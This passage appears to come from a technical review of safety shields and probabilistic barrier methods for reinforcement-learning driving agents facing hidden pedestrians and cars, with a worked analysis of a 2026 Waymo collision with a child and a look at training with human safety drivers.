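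Treating an empty view as evidence that nobody is there fails when a pedestrian is standing still but the model predicts that people keep walking. In one example, the planner's belief that a pedestrian was present fell to zero, so the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian when they stepped out. Chen and colleagues prevented this by moving each imagined pedestrian back to its starting place while that place was out of view.

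The planner's starting belief that a pedestrian was present mattered even more. With a starting belief of 80%, it crashed in 5.3% of runs, compared with 12% at 40%, 29.3% at 20% and 75% at zero. The higher belief also slowed the car. Successful runs took an average of 8.7 seconds at 80%, compared with 6.4 at zero. All five test behaviours involved a pedestrian, so the experiment favoured a high starting belief and did not measure how much time it would waste when nobody was there.

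## Shields that allow for every possible hidden state

The pedestrian planner tested by Chen and colleagues crashed far more often when it started with a low estimate of the chance that someone was hidden. A shield doesn't need such an estimate if it allows for every possible hidden state, however unlikely. Carr and colleagues combined a shield of this kind with deep reinforcement learning in 2022. Like the TUM group's set-based prediction, their shield covers everything its assumptions allow, and it also accounts for what the agent could find out by looking.

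### Tracking what remains possible

The belief support is the set of states to which the agent's belief gives a probability above zero. After action $a$ and observation $o$, a support $B$ becomes

$$B'=\{\,s' : T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(s',a,o)>0\,\}$$

This is a Bayesian update without the probabilities. It lists every state that could come next, then removes those that could not have produced the observation.

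The blind T-junction illustrates this, although the example is not from the paper. Let "car" mean that a car on the main road is close enough to hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle pulls out now, and "clear" mean that there is no such car. When the ego vehicle is at the line and the van blocks its view, the support contains both states. If it waits and again sees no car, the support still contains both, because a hidden car may have stopped behind the van, or a new one may have arrived on a road that was clear.

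Now suppose the ego vehicle can creep to a point that is still short of the lane and has a full view of the main road. Any observation there leaves only one possible state.

### Staying where safety is still possible

A support is "winning" if, starting from it, the agent can reach the goal with probability one without ever entering a bad state. The winning region is the set of all such supports. The shield permits an action only if the resulting support is in the winning region whatever the agent observes next.

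One way to find the region is to start with all supports and delete those that contain a bad state. The next step is to delete any support from which every action might lead to a deleted one, or from which the agent cannot be sure of reaching the goal, and to repeat this until nothing changes. Carr and colleagues use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a solution to a large set of logical conditions. At the junction, the result is:

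| Position | Possible states | Wait | Creep | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the line | Clear or car | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
| At the viewing point | Clear | Permitted | – | Permitted |
| At the viewing point | Car | Permitted | – | Blocked |

The shield permits creeping because both possible outcomes are winning. The ego vehicle can cross if the road is clear, or wait for a gap if a car is coming.

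If there is no viewing point, for instance because a wall runs right up to the lane, no safe action can rule out the hidden car, so the position at the line is no longer winning. A shield that only had to prevent collisions would still permit waiting, and the ego vehicle would never cross. The same happens if the ego vehicle would have to put its front bumper in the lane to see past the van.

The shield does not select a safe route, even when one exists. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but they give no limit on how long this takes. An agent that prefers waiting could stay at the line for a long time.

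### What the shield has to know

The shield needs a model of which states can follow which and which observations each state can produce, but not the transition probabilities. Lowering the chance of a hidden car from 20% to 0.002% does not change the shield's table, because "car" stays in the support, the set of states with probability above zero. An underestimate that would make a POMDP planner cross without a clear view therefore has no effect on the shield.

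The guarantee fails if the model leaves out something that can happen. Suppose a driveway joins the main road near the junction, but the model has no transition for a car pulling out of it. The ego vehicle detects no traffic from the viewing point, the support shrinks to "clear", and the shield permits crossing. If a car then comes out of the driveway, the ego vehicle is in its path. A motorcycle travelling faster than the model's maximum speed would cause the same problem.

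Including too many transitions is less dangerous. Carr and colleagues show that a shield that only has to avoid bad states remains safe when the model contains transitions that never occur, because these can only make it more restrictive. If the shield also has to keep the goal within reach, the model must list exactly the possible transitions. Otherwise the shield might rely on a viewing point that a fence stops the ego vehicle from reaching.

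### Tests in grid worlds

Carr and colleagues tested their shield in six grid worlds, none of which represents traffic. In Obstacle, an agent that does not know exactly where it started must cross a maze of traps. In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. Evade and Avoid require the agent to get past moving robots, and Intercept requires it to catch one. In Rocks, the agent must collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones.

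The experiments trained agents with five algorithms, including deep Q-networks. The main results are for REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy after complete runs so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The table gives the number of runs that broke the safety rule, averaged over the six worlds. Training lasted 5,000 runs.

| Setting | During training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
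| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly switched off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually phased out | 27 | 5 |

The agent broke the rule in 63% of its training runs without a shield and in none with the shield on throughout, as the proof guarantees when the model is correct.

In the last two settings, the agent trained with the shield for the first 1,000 runs. When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 runs, because the shield had kept it from trying dangerous actions and learning to avoid them. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell slowly from one to zero, so the agent occasionally took an action that the shield would have blocked, and learned from the penalty. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield where a violation is unfortunate but not critical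 for safety, a condition that most road collisions would not meet.

The shield also sped up learning in most of the worlds. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it received the reward for success from the start of training.

The shield helped only a little in Evade, where it often blocked nothing. Some of the actions it did block were very unlikely to cause a collision, so an unshielded agent that took them earned about the same average reward. The same difficulty arises when a van hides a rarely used road, because a collision there is unlikely and so has little effect on average reward.

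Evade also has an action similar to creeping. The agent can see only nearby squares, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked two moves because the hidden robot might have been in the way, and the agent scanned instead.

### Why knowing the possible states is not enough

Carr and colleagues also gave unshielded agents the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in, as an extra input. This helped the agents learn faster but did not make them safe, because they still had to find out which actions were dangerous in those states.

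In an example from Obstacle, a deep Q-network received a support with several possible positions. It estimated a value of 784 for moving south, 733 for west, 687 for east and 606 for north. Moving south was good from some of the positions but risked a trap from another. The agent moved south twice and hit a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000.

In another test, an unshielded agent received the observation, the support and a list of the actions the shield would have permitted. It still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. Shielded agents also benefited from knowing the support. In Obstacle, REINFORCE needed about 2,000 runs to learn without the support and far fewer with it.

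A shield can make an agent miss a deadline. In Refuel, the shield sometimes makes the rover turn back and recharge because it might otherwise run out of power. When runs were very short, an unshielded rover did better because it risked heading for the goal without recharging. The shielded rover did equally well when it had more time.

### Splitting a large problem into smaller ones

A model with $n$ states has $2^n-1$ non-empty supports, which is about 137 billion for the small Obstacle maze with its 37 states. The agent can reach only some of them, and computing the maze's shield took two seconds. The shield for Avoid, the largest of the six worlds with 5,976 states, took nearly three minutes.

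Traffic models are much larger. In the table that Bouton and colleagues built for a T-junction, the other car alone has 793 states, which would give more than $10^{238}$ supports. Most would never occur, but the rest could still be too many to compute.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the computation needed by dividing the environment into parts. Each part contains its own states and any states just outside it that the agent could enter in one step. They compute a separate shield for each part, and can compute several at once. If a part does not contain the goal, its shield uses an exit that leads towards the goal as the target instead. The agent may take an action only if the action passes the shield of every part where the agent might be.

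The proof requires every state to belong to at least one part, and every possible starting state to count as a starting state in every part that contains it. The proof covers only the avoidance of bad states. If the agent could be in either of two parts whose shields permit different actions, it may have no permitted action left.

The table compares computation times in seconds for one shield covering the whole environment and for the split version. For each environment, it lists the largest version that the single shield could handle, then a larger version. Carr and colleagues stopped any computation that reached 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

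| Environment | States | Single shield | Split shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 |
| Evade | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade | 16,391 | Timed out | 1,609 |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 |

Carr and colleagues say this handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. In the table, however, the number of states rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 5 within each environment, which supports a smaller claim. A still larger version of Evade took 9,601 seconds with the split shield, but the paper does not give its total number of states. The number of supports may have grown much faster than the number of states.

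The split shields also prevented every violation during and after training. Agents that used them succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with no shield. After training, the success rate was 95% with either kind of shield and 40% without one.

The researchers chose the divisions by hand. They cut Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants, and split Evade and Intercept into 16 parts according to the positions of the agent and the other robot. They suggest automating this by finding groups of states with few connections between the groups. A junction might have natural divisions, such as the approach, the viewing point and each lane, but nobody has tested the method on one.

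### An emergency brake for hidden streets

Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024) applied a simpler shield to driving in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*. The shield divides the road ahead into sections and records when another road user will enter and leave each one, and who has the right of way. The agent assumes that there is a stationary vehicle at the start of the nearest partly hidden patch of road. The shield does not track supports or compute a winning region.

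The agent, a deep Q-network, first chooses an acceleration. If the ego vehicle has to give way and has only just enough distance left to stop, the shield replaces that choice with emergency braking at 7 m/s². The condition is

$$0\le d_{\text{junction}}-d_{\text{braking}}<d_{\text{threshold}}$$

where $d_{\text{junction}}$ is the distance to the place where the paths cross and $d_{\text{braking}}$ is the stopping distance. The agent receives a penalty when the shield has to brake harder than it chose to, so it learns to slow down earlier.

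At 50 km/h, the stopping distance is about 14 metres. If a car comes into view when the ego vehicle is 10 metres from the crossing point, the difference is negative and, as the formula stands, the shield does not brake. Assuming a vehicle at the hidden patch is therefore essential, because this can make the ego vehicle slow down before it gets that close.

Haritz and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on large, randomly generated street networks with buildings that blocked the view. Each test had 30 to 120 other cars and as many pedestrians. They report collisions divided by average speed, so multiplying their figures by the average speed gives the approximate number of collisions.

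| Policy | Reported rate | Approximate collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-to-collision rule | 5.0 | 121 |
| Time-to-collision rule with creeping | 2.43 | 51 |
| Shield with simple acceleration | 0.13 | 3 |
| Shield with a standard car-following rule | 0.09 | 2 |
| Shield with agent trained on large networks | 0.10 | 2 |
| Shield with agent trained on one small network | 0.05 | 1 |

The best agent's reported collision rate is 42.5% below that of the car-following rule, but this amounts to one collision instead of two, which could easily be chance. The agent also drove about 13% more slowly. The larger difference is between the policies with the shield and those without it. With the shield, even a policy that simply accelerated to 50 km/h had only about three collisions. Haritz and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions of the car-following rule and the two learned agents to the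 simulated drivers.

There is no proof that the braking rule prevents every collision. The rule depends on correct predictions of other road users' speeds, distances and turns, which the researchers expect will be hard to get on a real road. They designed the shield to work during training also, but do not report how many collisions occurred then.

### Certain safety or being able to move

A shield that allows for every possible state can stop the ego vehicle even when nothing blocks its view. The simulated sensors used by Bouton and colleagues missed a visible road user 10% of the time. With such sensors, an empty view from the viewing point fits both "clear" and "car", so the support never shrinks and the ego vehicle never crosses. Looking again does not help, because the shield treats any nonzero probability the same. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the same car in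 ten looks would be one in ten billion, but the shield would still allow for the car.

A designer could get the ego vehicle moving again by assuming that the sensors never miss a nearby car, but this would accept a risk without estimating its size. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate the risk from data. They assume the possible movements and their probabilities are known, but the sensors' error rates are uncertain. From labelled examples, they calculate a range for the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Their shield then tracks a range of beliefs and permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under the worst belief in that range.

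In a small example from the paper, an action is safe only in the first of two states. The agent initially gives that state a probability between 40% and 60%. It then receives a reading that has a probability of 70–90% in the first state and 20–40% in the second. The lowest possible new probability of the first state is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx 54\%$$

and the highest is about 87%. The shield uses the lower figure, so it would permit the action at a required probability of 50% but block it at 60%.

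Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with the 2022 one. In a simulated aircraft-taxiing task with unreliable camera readings, the 2022 shield had no winning region and blocked almost every run from the start. In a modified Obstacle maze, it left the agent with no permitted action in 98–99% of runs. It worked about as well as the other shields on a pole-balancing task where the readings almost identified the state. A modified version of Refuel had too many supports for the shield to be computed.

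The table gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. The second shield uses a single estimate of the sensors' error rates instead of a range. For the two newer shields, the table shows results for the setting with the fewest failures.

| Shield | Aircraft taxiing | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every possible state (2022) | Almost all stuck | 1–2 / 98–99 |
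| Single estimate | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52 |
| Range of estimates | 25.5 / 21.5 | 6 / 80 |

Using probabilities let more runs continue, but more runs also failed. The 2022 shield's few failures may have occurred because Scarbro and Mangal built it from estimated error rates, which could omit some readings that were possible in the tests.

Their guarantee also weakens with every step. If each action has to be safe with probability 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. In the taxiing task, 66% of runs at that setting avoided failure. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the range of error rates estimated from the data may be wrong.

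Allowing some risk creates a further difficulty, even for an agent that sees everything. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without blocking some policies that would have respected it. In the paper's example, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. Each place offers an action that always ends badly, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy can take the bad action in one of the places and stay within the limit, but not in both. When the agent chooses the bad action in one place, the shield has no record of what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but permitting it in both places would let a policy exceed the limit.

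The new shields enforce a limit on risk and permit as much as they can within it. In a slippery corridor with a pit, a strict shield that allowed no avoidable risk permitted only 2% of one agent's choices, while a new shield with a 10% limit permitted about 20%. With a 5% limit, the new shield permitted no more than the strict one, so a small tolerance may not be enough to get an agent moving, and a car would need a limit far below 5%.

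Other work in 2026 reduces how much a designer has to know in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns a range of transition probabilities from data and builds a shield that is safe with high confidence during and after training. The method assumes that the agent sees the full state. Brorholt and colleagues make the same assumption for their adaptive filter. They suggest starting with an optimistic filter to encourage exploration and tightening it later. On a road, this would allow the most risk at the start of training, when the agent has little experience.

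None of these shields makes an agent look for a better view. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) combines a controller that heads for the goal, a separate controller that gathers information, and a filter that limits risk over a fixed period. At the blind T-junction, an information-gathering controller could move the ego vehicle to the viewing point, so the agent would not have to learn to creep by trial and error.

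## Limiting the risk from pedestrians who cannot be seen

A pedestrian can step out from behind a parked truck at any moment, so a car that allows for every possibility may never get past the truck. The method in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) instead keeps the probability of hitting someone below a limit that the designer chooses. It restricts the car's acceleration before anyone comes into view.

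### From a safety margin to a safety probability

The method adapts the control barrier function, a common tool for keeping a machine within a set of safe states. The designer defines a margin $h$ that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\eta h$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, the margin could be the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. If $\eta$ is 0.2 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by 4 metres per second, but a margin of 5 metres by only 1. The margin shrinks ever more slowly and never drops below zero.

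To calculate the margin, the controller has to know where the danger is. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021), replaced the margin with the probability that a system starting in a given state will stay in the safe set for a given time. "Myopically verifiable" means that the controller checks a condition on the next moment only, although the result covers a longer period.

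*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) separates two such probabilities. One is the chance of staying safe if the current controller carries on, and the other is the chance if later actions may change. The table that Bouton and colleagues built for a T-junction contains the second kind, because it assumes that the ego vehicle drives as safely as possible after each action. Wang and colleagues estimate the first kind, using only what the car can observe:

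$$\Psi(I)=\Pr(\text{no collision in the next } T \text{ seconds}\mid I)$$

While nobody is in view, the information $I$ is just the ego vehicle's position and speed.

### Simulating pedestrians in advance

A program estimates $\Psi$ by simulating the same approach many times:

1. It places the ego vehicle at a chosen position and speed, with the truck beside the road.
2. It draws random times at which pedestrians set off from behind the truck.
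3. It lets the ordinary controller drive, and brakes as soon as a pedestrian is visible.
4. It records a failure if the car comes too close to a pedestrian, and a success if the car gets past or ten seconds go by.

The share of successes is the estimate of $\Psi$ for that position and speed. Wang and colleagues repeated this for positions 2 metres apart and speeds 0.5 m/s apart, so the car only has to look up the estimate while driving. They contrast their method with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and guarantees safety only for that period. Looking further ahead makes each plan slower to compute.

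The estimates contain sampling error. If the true value is 0.95 and the program runs 1,000 simulations, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

### A limit on acceleration

If the designer tolerates a collision probability of $\epsilon$, the new margin is $\Psi-(1-\epsilon)$. Putting it into the barrier condition gives

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt}\ge-\eta\left(\Psi-(1-\epsilon)\right)$$

The main experiments use $\eta=0.2$. With this setting and a required safety probability of 0.95, a current probability of 0.98 may fall by at most 0.006 per second, while one of 0.93 must rise by at least 0.004 per second.

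The probability changes because the car moves and because its speed changes. If $p$ is its position, $v$ its speed and $u$ its acceleration, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial v}\,u+\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial p}\,v\ge-\eta\left(\Psi-(1-\epsilon)\right)$$

The program calculates the two slopes by comparing neighbouring entries in the table. Only $u$ is then unknown, which leaves a simple limit on acceleration.

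Take a car approaching the truck at 8 m/s with a safety probability of 0.96. Each further metre lowers the probability by 0.004, and each extra metre per second of speed lowers it by 0.03. (These figures are invented.) The condition is

$$-0.03u-0.032\ge-0.002,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\le-1$$

The car has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, although the road ahead looks empty. If a learned policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the correction changes this to braking at 1 m/s², the closest permitted value. If the policy outputs braking at 2 m/s², the correction leaves it unchanged.

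Close to the crossing, speeding up can be safer because the car clears the crossing before a pedestrian reaches its path. The slope of risk with respect to speed then changes sign, and the limit becomes a minimum acceleration. In one simulated run, the car slowed on the approach and accelerated once it had passed the point where the sign changes.

### Tests behind a parked truck

Wang and colleagues tested the method at an intersection in the CARLA simulator. Pedestrians came out from behind a parked truck and crossed at a steady 1 m/s. The first usually set off within a few seconds, and the others followed about six seconds apart. The ordinary controller was a cruise control that held the car's starting speed.

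The comparison included five other methods. One held a steady speed and braked only for visible pedestrians. A worst-case rule braked briefly whenever the estimated risk was above zero. OA-MPC planned around phantom pedestrians who could walk at up to 1 m/s. Another planner always stopped at the intersection before crossing. TransFuser was a neural network trained to drive by imitating an expert.

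The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the average travel time in seconds. The column headings give the starting distance and speed, and the last column averages all five starting conditions in the paper.

| Method | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 / 26.9 | 2 / 23.5 | 0 / 11.2 | 0.8 / 21.6 |
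| Worst-case rule | 0 / 55.5 | 2 / 31.4 | 2 / 22.6 | 0.8 / 37.7 |
| Always stop first | 4 / 34.6 | 4 / 28.8 | 2 / 25.3 | 4.0 / 29.9 |
| OA-MPC | 6 / 38.3 | 10 / 29.2 | 18 / 27.5 | 10.8 / 33.6 |
| TransFuser | 47 / 33.8 | 30 / 19.1 | 20 / 8.3 | 37.4 / 22.6 |
| Steady speed | 0 / 32.7 | 26 / 9.3 | 10 / 14.9 | 20.0 / 17.7 |

The new method had as few collisions as the worst-case rule and was over 40% faster. The worst-case rule is a crude baseline, though, because it brakes as hard for a tiny risk as for a large one. Wang and colleagues attribute some of OA-MPC's collisions to an inaccurate model of the car, and suggest that TransFuser failed because the scene differed from those it was trained on. Their own method used a table built from the same pattern of pedestrians as the tests, which gave it an advantage.

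The tolerated collision probability was 5% or 10%, depending on the starting condition. Each result comes from 50 runs, and one collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Across all five conditions there were two collisions in 250 runs, so the average rate is below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. The method therefore probably stayed within its limits on average, but the limits were loose, since a car that passed ten such trucks a day at a 5% risk each time would hit someone every two days on average.

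A realistic limit would also need far more simulation. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the risk from one starting position and speed is below one in a million takes about three million simulated runs without a collision.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that if the safety probability starts at or above $1-\epsilon$ and every action satisfies the condition, the average safety probability never falls below $1-\epsilon$. Writing $h_k$ for the margin at step $k$ and $\Delta t$ for the length of a step, the condition implies

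$$\mathbb{E}[h_{k+1}]\ge(1-\eta\,\Delta t)\,\mathbb{E}[h_k]$$

At each 0.05-second step, the average margin keeps at least 99% of its size, so it can approach zero but cannot become negative.

The safety probability is an average over all the situations that could be behind the truck. If someone steps out on 4% of approaches and the car always hits them, the safety probability is still 96%, so a 5% tolerance would allow the car to approach without braking. The method therefore slows the car most where pedestrians often appear, and gives little protection to someone crossing at a place that few people use. When such a person does appear, it may be too late for any action to bring the probability back to the required level.

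The starting condition can also fail, because a car that comes round a bend and finds a truck just ahead may already be going too fast. The proof assumes that a suitable action exists, but one may not. The required braking may exceed what the car can do, or the slope for speed may be close to zero, in which case changing speed has almost no effect on the probability. Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing the tolerance when the program cannot find a suitable action, but this also weakens the guarantee.

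The printed algorithm also differs from the theorem, which requires the condition to hold at every step. The algorithm does not override the ordinary controller until the safety probability has dropped to the required level. In the worked example, the car would keep its speed when the safety probability was 0.96 and start braking about 0.3 seconds later, when it was around 0.95. The theorem does not cover the resulting overshoot, though it would be small.

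The late correction would also explain why the average trip lengthened from 19.8 to 23.3 seconds when Wang and colleagues raised $\eta$ from 0.05 to 1. This was unexpected because, in an ordinary barrier function, a larger $\eta$ lets the margin shrink faster, so the car should drive less cautiously. When the margin is already below the required level, however, a larger $\eta$ requires a faster recovery and so more braking.

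The calculated risk depends on how pedestrians are assumed to move. In the test scenario, the car detected people no more than 6.5 metres to the side of its path. Someone walking at 1 m/s needs 6.5 seconds to cover that distance, but a child running at 3 m/s needs only 2.2 seconds. A table calculated for walkers would therefore overstate the safety of a street where children run, and the car could not detect the error before a child appeared.

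Wang and colleagues did not test the method on an agent that was still learning. It corrected only the fixed cruise control, and TransFuser drove without correction. In principle, the limit could act as an action filter during training. But the table describes what happens if the current controller stays in use, and a learning agent's controller changes with every update. The designer would have to recalculate the table repeatedly, or calculate it for a fixed controller that the agent does not follow.

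### A child behind a stopped SUV

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was in ordinary service, running released software rather than exploring, and the collision happened away from a junction. The case is still relevant to Wang and colleagues' problem because the girl was out of sight until she was almost in the car's path.

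According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV. It braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She stood up at once and walked to the side of the road. She reported minor injuries.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the US road safety regulator's investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, later gave a different account, based on video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026): the SUV was waiting in a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the last one and ran across between it and the SUV. The queue was to the left of the Waymo car, but the impact was near the car's right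 headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width, and a car arriving a moment later might have missed her.

Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The estimate comes from the company's own model, and Waymo did not say in its statement how far away she was when she came into view. If the human and the car both braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car to hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 mph.

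That comparison concerns how quickly a driver reacts once the child is visible. A car can react faster than any human and still be going too fast for what it can see. NHTSA's investigation, opened on 28 January, examines whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" as it approached, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around.

### How approach speed changes the impact

A short calculation separates the two questions. Let $v$ be the approach speed, $D$ the distance to the point of contact when the child first becomes visible, $t_r$ the delay before braking and $a$ the braking rate. If the car cannot stop in time and has started to brake, its impact speed $u$ satisfies

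$$u^2=v^2-2a\,(D-v\,t_r)$$

Neither Waymo nor the investigators have published $D$. If we assume a delay of 0.3 seconds and constant braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 5.4 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. Waymo's figure of 14 mph for a human driver then corresponds to a delay of 0.56 seconds. The table keeps the distance and braking rate fixed and changes only the approach speed.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, 0.3 s delay | Impact speed, 0.56 s delay |
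| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9.6 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13.4 mph | 19.2 mph |
| 25 mph | 21.4 mph | 25 mph |

Approaching at 20 mph instead of 17 would have cancelled nearly all the benefit of the faster reaction. At 25 mph, the speed limit where the crash occurred, the driver with the longer delay would not have begun to brake before impact. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped about 0.6 metres short.

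The result for 15 mph does not depend on the assumed delay or braking rate. With no delay at all, the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in the same distance is

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx15.9\text{ mph}$$

Any delay raises this figure, because a slower car also travels less far before it brakes. The calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance, but a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

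The adjoining part of the school zone, which ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site, had a 15 mph limit. A car leaving that part at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s², before braking. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* therefore goes beyond the published figures when it infers that the car was probably speeding in the 15 mph part moments earlier.

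Slowing down would have delayed the car only slightly, since passing a 35-metre queue at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about two seconds longer. But a car that slowed to 12 mph beside every line of stopped vehicles would be delayed repeatedly, mostly when no one was about to run out. A limit like Wang and colleagues' could slow the car only where someone is likely to run out, provided that the model assigns a high enough probability to children doing so outside a school in the morning. A model based on marked crossings could miss this case. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said that the girl entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

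Waymo has not said publicly how its software sets a car's speed beside stopped vehicles near a school. NHTSA asked how Waymo's cars handle school zones, but the answers are blank in the public copy of the company's reply. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the crash as under investigation. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's January investigation without reporting an outcome.

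## Training on real roads and training in simulation

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training. On a real road, a human in the car can take over before a mistake turns into a crash. In a simulator, crashes hurt nobody, but the agent learns only about the hidden traffic that the simulator contains.

### A private road and a safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained what they describe as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to drive a real car. The agent's task was to keep a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, in its lane on 250 metres of private road. It received images from one camera along with the car's speed and steering angle, and it chose a steering angle and a target speed.

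A deep Q-network has to compare a list of actions, which is awkward for steering because the wheel can be at any angle. Kendall and colleagues instead used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two networks. The critic estimates the Q-value of an action, and the actor learns to output the action that the critic rates highest. To explore, the program added random noise to the actor's output. The noise level was a compromise, because stronger noise makes the car try more actions but weaker noise is easier for the safety driver to anticipate.

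The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The total reward therefore reflected how far the car got before the episode ended, and the agent needed neither a map nor a lane detector. After each episode, the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the program updated the networks.

The table gives the best result for each method. The last agent received each image in a compressed form that a second network had learned to produce.

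| Policy | Training | Takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | None | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 22.7 |
| DDPG, full images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 | 143.2 |
| DDPG, compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 | – |

The last agent had practised over less than 200 metres in total, which is shorter than the road it then drove without help.

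These takeovers were easy to time because the safety driver could see the edge of the lane, and at 10 km/h a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops within about 3.3 metres. The car also did not have to learn to handle traffic. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the safety driver could end the episode and undo its effect on the networks.

Kendall and colleagues expected the method to become harder to use as the agent improved, because the agent would have fewer takeovers to learn from. They also warned that an agent rewarded for distance might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain.

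### Takeovers at a blind junction

At the blind T-junction, the van blocks the safety driver's view as well as the sensors'. Suppose the ego vehicle waits 2 metres short of the main road and then pulls out at 1.5 m/s². The driver again needs one second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver starts to react $t$ seconds after the car sets off, the car comes to rest after

$$\frac{1.5\,(t+1)^2}{2}+\frac{\left(1.5\,(t+1)\right)^2}{2\times 8}\approx 0.89\,(t+1)^2\ \text{metres}$$

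The car must stop within 2 metres to stay out of the lane, so $t$ can be at most half a second. In that time it moves 19 centimetres, which hardly changes the view past the van.

A driver who waited for a hidden car to appear before responding would be too late. If the driver could see 20 metres of the main road, a car doing 50 km/h would reach the junction 1.4 seconds after coming into view, and the driver would need one second of that to react.

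The driver can still prevent a crash by stopping the agent every time it tries to pull out blind, whether or not a car is coming. The driver then acts as an action filter, and the agent can learn from the takeovers that pulling out blind is a mistake. But this protection fails if the driver lets the agent pull out even once at the wrong moment. If the driver steps in only after seeing a car, the agent also gets a reward each time it blindly crosses an empty road.

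A human may also notice something the sensors miss, such as the sound of an engine. The agent cannot learn to respond to that cue because its input does not contain it.

### Recent training on real vehicles

Newer work has moved from an empty road to ordinary traffic. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A human could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

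The H-DSAC method needs no reward function. When the human takes over, the program records the human's action and the one the agent would have taken. It trains the value estimate towards 1 for the human's action and −1 for the agent's. Updates like those in Q-learning then spread these values to the moments when the human did not intervene, so the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers.

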